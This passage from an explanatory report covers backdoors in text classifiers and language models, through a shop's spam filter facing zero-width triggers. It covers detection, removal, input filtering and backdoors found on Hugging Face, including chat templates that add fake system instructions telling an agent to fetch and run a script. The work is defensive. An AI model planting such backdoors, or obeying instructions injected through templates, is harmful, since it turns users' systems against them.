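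The shop should therefore scan its model before fine-tuning, when an ordinary backdoor is usually strongest, and again afterwards in case the model had a dormant one like BadBone.

Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for today's largest language models and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them, because the number of possible inputs is too large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

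### Trying every short zero-width trigger

The size of the search is much less of a problem for short zero-width triggers. The 24 characters on the BadNL list can form 24ⁿ strings of n characters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000ⁿ phrases of n tokens:

| Length | Zero-width strings | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 576 | 2.5 billion |
| 3 | 13,824 | 125 trillion |

A set of 24 zero-width characters gives 24 + 576 + 13,824 = 14,424 strings of one to three characters. A defender can try them all without gradients, a base model or a theory of what a backdoor looks like inside the model.

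The shop could start with ten spam reviews that its classifier labels correctly, insert each string into each review, and count how many labels change to "genuine". Position may matter, so suppose the staff try the start, middle and end of the review, both inside a word and between words. Testing these six positions takes 14,424 × 10 × 6 = 865,440 classifications. At 1,000 short reviews a second, a reasonable guess for a small classifier on a graphics card, the job takes about 14 minutes. Testing all two-token phrases the same way would take almost five years.

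Ten reviews are enough for a first pass. A trigger with an ASR of 90% has about a 0.01% chance of changing fewer than five of the ten labels, assuming the reviews behave independently. The staff can then use several hundred fresh reviews to retest every string that changed five or more labels.

Running the strings through the tokenizer first can often shorten the search. If the tokenizer deletes all 24 characters, there is nothing to test. If it converts them all to the unknown token, testing one string inside a word is enough. The full search is necessary only if the tokenizer distinguishes between the characters.

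Some clean classifiers also change their labels when a hidden character breaks up a word such as "scam", as in Pajola and Conti's attack. The staff should put the strings inside neutral words, such as "the", and repeat the test on a clean model with the same tokenizer. If a string changes labels only in the suspect model, that is strong evidence of a backdoor.

The search is exhaustive only under these assumptions:

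- The trigger is one unbroken string of at most three characters, all from the list of 24. Unicode has other invisible characters, and strings of four characters would add 331,776 more candidates.
- The trigger works by itself in at least one of the tested positions. A backdoor that also requires a certain topic or length of text would escape.
- The payload is a wrong label that the test can reveal. Spam reviews expose the payload "genuine", but the staff would need genuine reviews to expose the payload "spam".
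- The staff use the same tokenizer and clean-up settings as in deployment.

Nobody appears to have published such a search, so its speed and reliability are estimates. It is also much less practical for a large language model, because each test takes longer and the tester has to recognise an unknown payload in free text instead of counting changed labels. Researchers have used CLIBE, another scanner, to look for backdoors on public hubs, where the number of models adds to the work.

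### What the impossibility results prove

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. Khilar summarises three such results:

| Researchers | Networks covered | Who cannot detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Two-layer networks with a random first layer | Any auditor with realistic computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image networks | Any auditor with realistic computing power |
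| Bogdanov and colleagues | A class of deep feed-forward networks | Any auditor, even with unlimited computing power |

A backdoor is "undetectable" in this sense if no test can tell an auditor whether a network is clean or backdoored noticeably better than guessing. To prove their result, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain mathematical problems, which involve finding a faint structure hidden in random-looking data, are hard to solve. The attacker hides the same kind of structure in the network's random first layer, so a scanner that could detect the backdoor could also solve the hard problem. The proof would no longer hold if someone found a fast way to solve that problem.

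The results also rule out trigger recovery wherever detection is impossible. An auditor who recovered the trigger could confirm it by running the model, and would then have detected the backdoor.

In all three cases, the attacker constructs the weights deliberately. An attacker who only poisons training data has less control, because ordinary training has to find the weights. Kaneko argues that this difference is decisive, because poisoning can install a backdoor only if the model can learn a rule for recognising the trigger. On this argument, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any rule that training can learn. Khilar, who also summarises the argument, regards the 14 recovered triggers as an example of this.

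Kaneko's argument is more reassuring about poisoned data than about downloaded models, because the publisher of a hub model can set its weights by any method, including by hand, and the shop can't tell from the file which one was used. The argument also doesn't provide a practical scanner for large models.

The impossibility proofs don't apply to a short zero-width trigger, however the attacker installed it, because they require a set of possible triggers too large to search. If one of the 14,424 strings reliably changes the classifier's labels, a tester who tries them all will see the change, even if its cause is well hidden in the weights.

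## How can a backdoor be removed or its trigger blocked?

Deleting zero-width characters before the text reaches the tokenizer blocks any trigger made of them, even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor. Removing a backdoor from the weights is harder. Several methods have cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to about the level of a clean model, but they may require a trusted base model, the poisoned training data or a good guess at the payload. Only one test described here removed a backdoor that had a zero-width trigger, and the model was an image generator. In nearly all the removal tests, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

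### Deleting hidden characters

The rule takes a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for each text, as the last step before the tokenizer:
    cleaned = text without its Unicode format characters
    if cleaned differs from text:
        log the deleted characters and their positions
    send cleaned to the tokenizer
```

If U+200B is removed from a review before tokenization, a "great" that contained it reaches the tokenizer as the plain word, so the model cannot respond to the hidden character.

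Deleting zero-width characters has to be the last cleaning step because other steps can put hidden characters back. *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, cleans text in five steps. The third deletes zero-width characters, but the fifth inserts one to stop outside text from closing a quoted block of code, so the model can still receive a hidden character. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) points out that a filter that runs after the tokenizer is too late. It also recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text and logging whatever was removed.

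The log is useful because deleting hidden characters destroys the evidence of an attack. The shop could also classify both the original and filtered versions of any review that the filter changed, and hold the review for a person to check if the labels differ. A difference would show the staff which reviews to investigate, but it would not prove that the model has a backdoor, since hidden characters can also confuse a clean classifier.

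A filter that relies on a short list of characters can miss others. *enclawed* lists five zero-width characters and, in another step, deletes nine that control text direction. The BadNL experiments drew on 24. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, deletes all characters in Unicode's "format" category and reports that this takes almost no extra computing time. That category still leaves out some invisible characters, such as the variation selectors that choose between two versions of a symbol.

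The developers of *DeBERTa-ConPara* at first cleaned both their training data and the texts they wanted to classify. Cleaning only the texts to be classified gave better protection, because the raw training data taught the model to cope with altered text. Raw training data may also help against backdoors. In the image-generation test by Zhai's team, ordinary captions containing U+200B weakened or removed the backdoor, so the shop may do better to leave any hidden characters in its own correctly labelled training reviews.

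### The cost for Persian, Indic scripts and emoji

Graves recommends filtering hidden text before the model receives it, but warns that deleting every zero-width character breaks legitimate uses in Indic scripts and emoji. In Persian, deleting the zero-width non-joiner can turn the word for "bodies" into the word for "lonely". Deleting the zero-width joiner splits the emoji of a woman at a computer into separate emoji of a woman and a laptop.

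The simplest way to limit the damage is to clean only the copy of the text that goes to the model and display the original, so customers see the correct spelling. An occasional altered word probably has little effect on a spam filter, but it could cause a translation system to get the sentence wrong.

A site with many Persian or Indian customers could instead keep the two joining characters where the writing system uses them:

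| Character | Keep a single one | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-joiner, U+200C | Between two Arabic-script letters, or next to the Indic sign that suppresses a vowel | Delete |
| Joiner, U+200D | Between the parts of an emoji, or next to the same Indic sign | Delete |
| Zero width space, U+200B | Only in Thai, Khmer or similar text, if the model needs the word breaks | Delete |

These rules delete every hidden character inside an English word, and runs of several hidden characters. They may still remove a few legitimate characters. They also let through a trigger made of a single joiner in a permitted place. Ordinary emoji or Persian spelling would set off that backdoor too, though, which would make it easier to notice.

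### Triggers that the filter lets through

The filter does not block triggers based on a rare word, a writing style, a topic or the length of a conversation. It also misses lookalike letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* replaces these using a hand-made table, because Unicode normalisation does not convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. The shop would have to apply such a table only to words that mix alphabets, or it would garble Russian reviews.

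Blocking a zero-width character leaves the backdoor in the weights, so a typo that produces the same unknown token might still activate it.

### Pruning

Pruning switches off the parts of a model that seem to carry the backdoor. An early version, fine-pruning, sets some weights to zero and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested fine-pruning on BERT film-review classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. When they pruned as much as they could while keeping clean accuracy above 89%, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% for all seven. Pruning more than about 80% of the weights weakened a backdoor but lowered the classifier's accuracy too much.

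Li and colleagues proposed a more selective method for chat models that answer harmful requests when they receive a trigger. It first searches for strings that have this effect, then compares each neuron's average activity with and without such a string. It would flag a neuron whose average activity quadruples, for example from 0.5 on ordinary prompts to 2.0 on triggered ones. The method then multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by a factor below 1.

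Across six language models, this reduced the ASR by more than 95%, which would take an ASR of 60% to below 3%. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons and preserved 97% of normal performance on average. The defender needs the weights and some harmful and harmless prompts, but not the attacker's data. The search may find strings that would also defeat a clean model's safety training, so finding one does not confirm a backdoor.

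The choice of neurons matters because the parts of a model that reveal a trigger may contribute little to the payload, as Khilar found with weights.

### Mixing in a trusted model

Fine-mixing replaces most of the suspect weights with those of a trusted base model. Suppose the shop's classifier is a stranger's fine-tuned version of BERT. The shop downloads the original BERT from Google and combines the two models:

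w_mixed = m × w_suspect + (1 − m) × w_base

For each weight, m is randomly 1 or 0, so the mixed model takes that weight from one model or the other. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, keeping about a fifth of the suspect weights worked best. The mixed model classifies poorly at first, so the defender fine-tunes it on a small clean dataset, which had 64 examples in most of the tests.

Those few examples contain hardly any rare tokens, so fine-tuning would leave a rare trigger's embedding row almost untouched. A second step, E-PUR, deals with this by scoring every row:

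score = ‖change in the row‖ / log(max(f, 20))

E-PUR scores each token's embedding row by dividing its change from the base model by the logarithm of f, the token's frequency in ordinary text. The division corrects for common words changing more during normal training. A very rare token whose row has moved by 1.3 scores 1.3 / 3.0, or 0.43, while a word that occurs a million times and has moved by 0.9 scores 0.07. E-PUR then resets the 200 highest-scoring rows, out of about 30,000, to their values in the base model.

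The table gives the average ASR over seven backdoors, all of which started at 100%:

| Dataset | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | After Fine-mixing with E-PUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| IMDB | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 12% |

On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. At that accuracy, a classifier mislabels about a tenth of ordinary sentences, so much of the remaining 17% may be normal error. E-PUR helped most against an attack that changed only the trigger's embedding row, where it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 45% to 14%. Fine-mixing also reduced the ASR of a trigger based on sentence structure from 98% to 22%.

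Fine-mixing did worse on harder tasks. For classifiers that decide whether two questions mean the same thing, one backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% after treatment with 64 clean examples, and 38% with 512. Clean accuracy also fell by seven to nine points. When Rachapudi and colleagues applied Fine-mixing to larger language models, the ASR was still 27% to 35%.

The method assumes that the base model is clean. If the base model's publisher planted the backdoor, mixing puts backdoored weights back into the model. E-PUR should work against a zero-width character that has its own embedding row, because that token is rare in ordinary text. It would probably be less effective if the tokenizer split the character into bytes that it also uses for common punctuation.

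*Lethe* (2025) uses a small clean dataset to train a separate model, then merges that model with the suspect one. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method that needs pairs of clean and backdoored models. It finds what the backdoors' weight changes have in common and removes similar changes from the suspect model.

### Cleaning up with the poisoned data

A user who has the poisoned training data can use it to look for the trigger. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) train only the embedding rows on the suspect data and look for the rows that change most. A trigger is easier to learn than the real task, so its rows change faster than those of ordinary words. In each suspicious row, they replace the numbers that changed more than average with the corresponding numbers from the row for the padding token, a filler that carries no meaning. They then fine-tune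 the model on a little clean data.

On three datasets, this reduced the ASR of inserted words and sentences from 100% to between 1% and 6%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Triggers based on sentence structure still had an ASR of 13% to 37%, probably because they depend less on particular words.

Jiang and colleagues also tried resetting the suspicious rows to their values in the original pretrained model. When the trigger was an ordinary sentence, the ASR stayed at 99.9%, compared with 5.5% for their own method. This is probably because the original rows still let the later layers recognise the sentence, while padding values make its words hard to tell apart. Resetting only the embedding rows may therefore leave the backdoor working.

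Backdoor Token Unlearning could help the shop if it bought poisoned reviews from a contractor. It is much less suitable for a downloaded model. The shop's own reviews contain no trigger, so training on them shouldn't change the trigger's embedding rows.

### Retraining on a recovered trigger

Once a defender has a candidate trigger, the most direct remedy is to train the model to ignore it. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for general pretrained models such as BERT, whose backdoors are meant to work on whatever task the user chooses. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean text.

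Patronus searches for tokens that greatly change the vector a model uses to represent a text. The vectors with and without a test trigger had a similarity of 0.97 in a clean BERT model and 0.08 in a backdoored one, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Patronus then adds the triggers it has found to copies of the user's training examples, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the originals and the copies. It can also delete or block those triggers in new inputs.

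Zhao and colleagues compared several defences on SST-2, using a version of the attack by Shen and colleagues that ties triggers to fixed vectors:

| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | 86% |
| ONION | 61% |
| Pruning | 48% |
| Patronus, with fine-tuning | 7.7% |
| Clean model, for comparison | 8.0% |

Clean accuracy was 92.1% both with Patronus and without any defence. The search covers either the model's own tokens or a dictionary of 7,000 words, and only the model's tokens could include a hidden character.

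If the shop suspects a zero-width trigger, it could skip the search and add characters from the BadNL list to copies of its reviews, singly and in short sequences, then fine-tune the model on these copies with their correct labels. It should also vary the position of the characters, which mattered in the image test. Nobody appears to have tested this method on a text classifier.

A defender without labelled examples can use the backdoored model as its own teacher, because its answers to clean inputs are usually correct. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes such a method for models that write by filling in masked words. It keeps a frozen copy of the model, f₀, and trains the other copy, f, to minimise:

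D(f₀(x), f(x + t)) + D(f₀(x), f(x))

D measures how far apart two predictions are, and t is the recovered trigger. The first term trains the model to answer a triggered input as if the trigger were absent, while the second keeps its answers to clean inputs unchanged. The method needs only a small set of unlabelled clean prompts.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights by orthogonalisation, a technique that prevents a model from moving its internal vectors in a chosen direction. For example, if that direction is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The defender doesn't need a base model or training data, but must already know the trigger.

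### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

A defender who cannot find the trigger may still be able to disrupt it by removing a different backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied language models with eight backdoors each. They trained a model to ignore one trigger and measured the attack success rate of the other seven.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor that controlled capital letters suppressed the French one too. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of others. A control model trained on about 84 million tokens of ordinary text without triggers kept all its backdoors.

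Bouger and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when removing two backdoors required similar changes inside the model. But all the triggers they added were sequences of three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore such sequences. The effect might not extend to a trigger made of a zero-width character.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for users of downloaded models. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same payload as the suspected one, then trains the model to ignore the dummy trigger. In chat models backdoored to answer harmful requests, different kinds of trigger changed the later layers in similar ways, and the procedure substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate.

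The defender has to guess the payload, which is hard when the target is a language model but easy when it is a classifier with two labels. The shop could plant and remove one dummy backdoor that triggers the label "genuine" and another that triggers "spam". Iwahana and colleagues mainly tested chat models, so it is unclear how well this would work on a classifier.

BackFlush, the method by Rachapudi and colleagues, teaches the model a set of science questions instead of planting a backdoor, then makes it forget them while continuing to train it on clean data. To make the model forget, it pushes the internal vectors for those questions in the opposite direction. In three language models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from between 93% and 99% to below 1%. The other defences in the comparison left it between 13% and 60%.

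These figures are among the lowest in the removal studies, but they are hard to interpret. The comparison does not include fine-tuning on the same clean data without the forgetting step, so it is unclear how much that step contributed. Rachapudi and colleagues describe BackFlush as needing no clean model, although its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean one. The text and the results table give different sizes for two of the three models.

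### The price of treating a clean model

Most downloaded models presumably have no backdoor, so a cautious user will often apply a removal method to a clean model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in image classifiers that were clean or had been trained on at most ten poisoned images. Seven of the eight methods lowered accuracy by between 0.13 percentage points (fine-tuning) and 5.70, and the eighth ruined the model. The loss also depended on how much clean data the defender had. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 with all of it. *Plato's Form* reports little harm to clean language models.

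Published results can also depend on information that a real user lacks. The benchmark that Xu and colleagues examined set the amount of pruning for one method by measuring the ASR, which requires the trigger. When they used a rule that ignored the ASR, the method lowered a clean model's performance by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

Bouger and colleagues came closest to testing removal on someone else's backdoor. They worked with Gaperon, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers during pretraining, and found that removing either backdoor also removed the other. However, one of the researchers had helped develop Gaperon. The team also knew both triggers, so it could check the result in a way that most users cannot.

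### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Checking where a model came from can prevent some attacks. If someone changes even one weight in a file, its hash no longer matches the published one. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it.

A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. The user still has to confirm that the key belongs to the right organisation, because an impostor can sign a file with their own key.

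The check should cover the tokenizer, its settings and any adapter as well as the main weights, since an attacker can use any of them. The user should also record the exact version so that a later upload cannot replace it unnoticed.

None of this detects a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it, because the file is authentic and its signature is valid. The publisher may have planted the backdoor or picked it up by training on poisoned web text. Zhang and colleagues also take the publisher on trust when they treat BERT's official weights as clean.

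A verified base model can also make removal unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues designed Fine-mixing for users with very little data, because BERT reached only 76% accuracy on SST-2 after fine-tuning on 64 sentences, compared with 92% on the full dataset. The shop has a few thousand labelled reviews, so it could discard the stranger's classifier and fine-tune the official BERT itself. It would then have to trust only Google and the source of its reviews.

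## Have backdoored models been found on public hubs?

Backdoored models have been found on public hubs, if backdoors outside the weights count. In November 2026, a security researcher found three models on Hugging Face with a trigger phrase and hidden instructions in their settings. Other models are suspected of having backdoors in their weights, but nobody appears to have confirmed that someone planted them. No known case used a zero-width trigger.

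### How CLIBE looks for a backdoor

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a scanner for text classifiers, found the strongest suspect. It was designed for triggers with no fixed words, such as a writing style. Trigger inversion does badly on these because there is no single string to recover, so CLIBE tests the weights instead. Its premise is that the parts of a model that produce the payload are inactive on clean text, but a small change to the weights can activate them without the trigger.

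To check the shop's classifier for the payload "genuine", the scanner would:

1. Collect ordinary reviews that the classifier labels "spam".
2. Slightly alter the weights of one attention layer until the classifier labels a few of these reviews "genuine".
3. Run the altered classifier on the remaining spam reviews and record how far the score for "genuine" is above or below the score for "spam".
4. Measure how widely these gaps vary.

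In a backdoored classifier, the alteration tends to activate the existing backdoor, so the other reviews also become "genuine", by similar margins. The margins vary more in a clean classifier. CLIBE sorts the margins into ranges and calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of reviews in each range. If the margins are spread evenly over eight ranges, the entropy is 2.08. If 80% fall in one range and 10% in each of two others, it is 0.64. CLIBE repeats this for every pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below a threshold.

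Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models, and the average AUC was above 0.98. Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. In one test, it detected 80% of backdoors whose attack success rate was about 82%.

### One suspect among 49 models

The team then used CLIBE to scan 49 text models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. That count alone is weak evidence of backdoors, because in some of the team's own tests CLIBE wrongly flagged 2.5% to 5% of clean models, which would produce one or two false alarms among 49.

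The researchers therefore ran the three models on texts with several kinds of trigger. Two of the models made few mistakes. The third, a BERT classifier for toxic comments, mislabelled 96% of the texts whose endings were written by a language model. Li, Liu and colleagues had built backdoors triggered by such endings in 2021. When the researchers checked in April 2024, the classifier had been downloaded more than 190,000 times in the previous month.

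Hugging Face thanked the team for reporting the model and suggested that they discuss it on its forum. A forum post, apparently by one of the researchers, identifies the model as JungleLee/bert-toxic-comment-classification and lists a film-review classifier, JiaqiLee/imdb-finetuned-bert-base-uncased, as a second suspect. The researcher had made test texts by having GPT-2 continue a passage, and the output often repeated the same phrase. The suspect models misclassified almost any text with such repetition, while other classifiers labelled the same texts correctly.

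Neither publisher appears to have replied publicly, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a finding. JungleLee describes the toxicity classifier as a version of BERT fine-tuned on 90% of a public dataset, with an AUC of 0.95 on 1,500 held-out comments. Hugging Face's file scan marks JungleLee's files "Safe", but the scan checks only for malware.

### Could it be an accident?

Neither CLIBE nor the test texts can show that someone planted the behaviour on purpose. Most comments in public collections of this kind are harmless, so a classifier might default to "non-toxic" when given strange, repetitive text. A long machine-written ending also makes the insult a smaller part of the comment.

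The researcher accepts that the test texts could count as adversarial examples, but argues that they point to tampering because they don't fool other models. That is evidence against a general weakness in BERT, but it doesn't rule out a peculiarity of this publisher's data or training, since the other classifiers may have learned from different comments.

The dataset is public, so someone could fine-tune several fresh copies of BERT on it and run the same test texts through them. If the copies made the same mistakes, the cause would probably be a shortcut in the data. If none did, deliberate poisoning would become more likely. Nobody appears to have published this test.

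A weaker report concerns spam filtering, the shop's own task. In *Security Report*, guychuk, a user writing for LuminAI Security, says that a spam classifier published by the Anti Spam Institute labelled every message containing the word "magnificent" as legitimate. The model's page listed about 1,160 downloads. The report doesn't give the number of tests or compare the model with a clean one. A clean classifier might also have learned to favour "magnificent" if the word occurred only in legitimate messages in the training data. Testing similar words, such as "splendid", on the same spam would help to show whether "magnificent" is special.

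### Five malicious models in a scan of 3.27 million

The evidence is much stronger for malicious content outside the weights. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), downloads had reached 2,807 by 29 November, and Hugging Face had removed all five models.

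All five used GGUF, a format that packs a language model's weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. One account uploaded two models with a Windows trojan after the weights, where model-running software ignores it. The account later changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan. The malware runs only if the user runs that command. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and some people may have downloaded a model twice or never run the command.

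The other account's three models contained a deliberate backdoor, with both a trigger and a payload. When a message included a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Because the backdoor was in the template, the weights could have been clean.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in chat templates across 18 models. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the average accuracy of factual answers fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy did not measurably change on questions without the phrase. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

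Templates are easier to inspect than weights. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. A hub could review that many by hand and then check each new one as it appears.

In a chat system, the template processes the user's message before the tokenizer does. A filter for zero-width characters therefore has to run before the template. Otherwise, the template could still be triggered by a character that the filter removes before tokenization.

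### Backdoors that fine-tuning doesn't touch

Fine-tuning doesn't change a malicious template or an altered tokenizer. The attack in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* changes the token number assigned to a word. In one example, a sentence calls a politician unpopular, but the model receives the number for a word with the opposite meaning and rates the sentence as positive.

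Fine-tuning doesn't change the altered tokenizer, but it might remove the tokenizer's effect. The model can learn what the affected word's new token ID means if the word is common in the user's data, but has little chance to do so if the word is rare.

An attacker can also alter the computation graph, the list of operations that turns an input into an output. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store this graph with the weights. The BadNets threat model excluded such changes because the user chose the architecture, but someone who downloads a complete ONNX file accepts the publisher's graph. *ShadowLogic* (2025) applies this attack to language models and locates the weakness in the exported file, not in the software that runs it.

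Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared a graph backdoor with an ordinary one in a small image model that detects people. The trigger was a red square, and the payload was the answer "no person":

| Model | Clean accuracy | Payload on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
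| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The graph backdoor had a persistence of 1. The ordinary backdoor had a persistence of 0.48, but that figure is misleading because the model without a backdoor gave the same answer for 36.2% of triggered images. Fine-tuning had in effect removed the ordinary backdoor. It was also a poor example of its kind, since planting it had lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning does not weaken a graph backdoor, but weak evidence about ordinary backdoors.

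The shop can avoid the problem by loading a weights-only file into a standard copy of BERT's code, which supplies its own graph, but it would still need a trusted tokenizer. Fine-tuning for longer or at a higher learning rate would not remove either kind of alteration, although it might weaken the effect of an altered tokenizer.

### What public demonstrations add

Some backdoored models on Hugging Face were uploaded openly. Bagwe uploaded a film-review classifier with "backdoored" in its name, and the research group BackdoorLLM maintains a benchmark of attacks on language models. In July 2026 Vulcora ran a public challenge with one secretly backdoored model among several decoys, and reported that every open-source scanner it had tried passed the models as clean. Such uploads make counts of "backdoored models" harder to interpret, because many of the models counted may be research material.

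In another demonstration, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight language model in 2026. She first fine-tuned it to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when it was told not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, the work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise.

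Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but doesn't mention a trigger. A model that wrote vulnerable code for every request would be dangerous, but ordinary tests could catch it. Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents in the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues, because she fine-tuned a finished model and could choose all of its new training data.

In two other demonstrations, the backdoors had clear trigger conditions. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher backdoored five open-weight models, using one adapter for each. The models inserted the payload every time they edited a file from the Linux kernel, but behaved normally on the other tasks tested. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model that classified all emails from a chosen domain as safe, even malicious ones. Planting a reliable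 backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics card.

None of these tests involved an actual victim. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect people who use the original release. The attacker still has to persuade someone to download the altered copy.

*Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a malware repository impersonating an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. Its page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated the number. Models have also been poisoned with few resources, but there is no confirmed case of an attacker combining such poisoning with impersonation to spread a backdoor in a model's weights.

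### What the counts can support

Five models in 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. This is not the rate of backdoored models on Hugging Face, because Düzgün's scanner would miss a backdoor in a classifier's weights. The scanner reads templates and looks for hidden data without running the model.

The count also reflects only the time of the scan. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes at least 3,501 malicious Hugging Face demo pages that led visitors to malware, with most of the activity on 29 and 30 November, just after the scan. By contrast, two models with malicious code apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

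CLIBE tested the weights of only 49 of the more than 800,000 models that Hugging Face then hosted, and found one suspected backdoor. The team chose models that people were downloading, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, and the suspected backdoor were real, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. Nobody has tested the weights of most hosted models, so these figures don't show whether backdoors are common or rare.

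These findings provide even less evidence about zero-width triggers. The suspect classifiers reacted to visible words or patterns, and Zeng and colleagues tested their three flagged models with machine-written endings, styles and sentence structures, not hidden characters. A hub could look for short zero-width triggers by trying every string of up to three zero-width characters on its most popular classifiers. At the speed estimated for the shop's classifier, testing 49 models for one payload each would take about 12 hours on a single graphics card.
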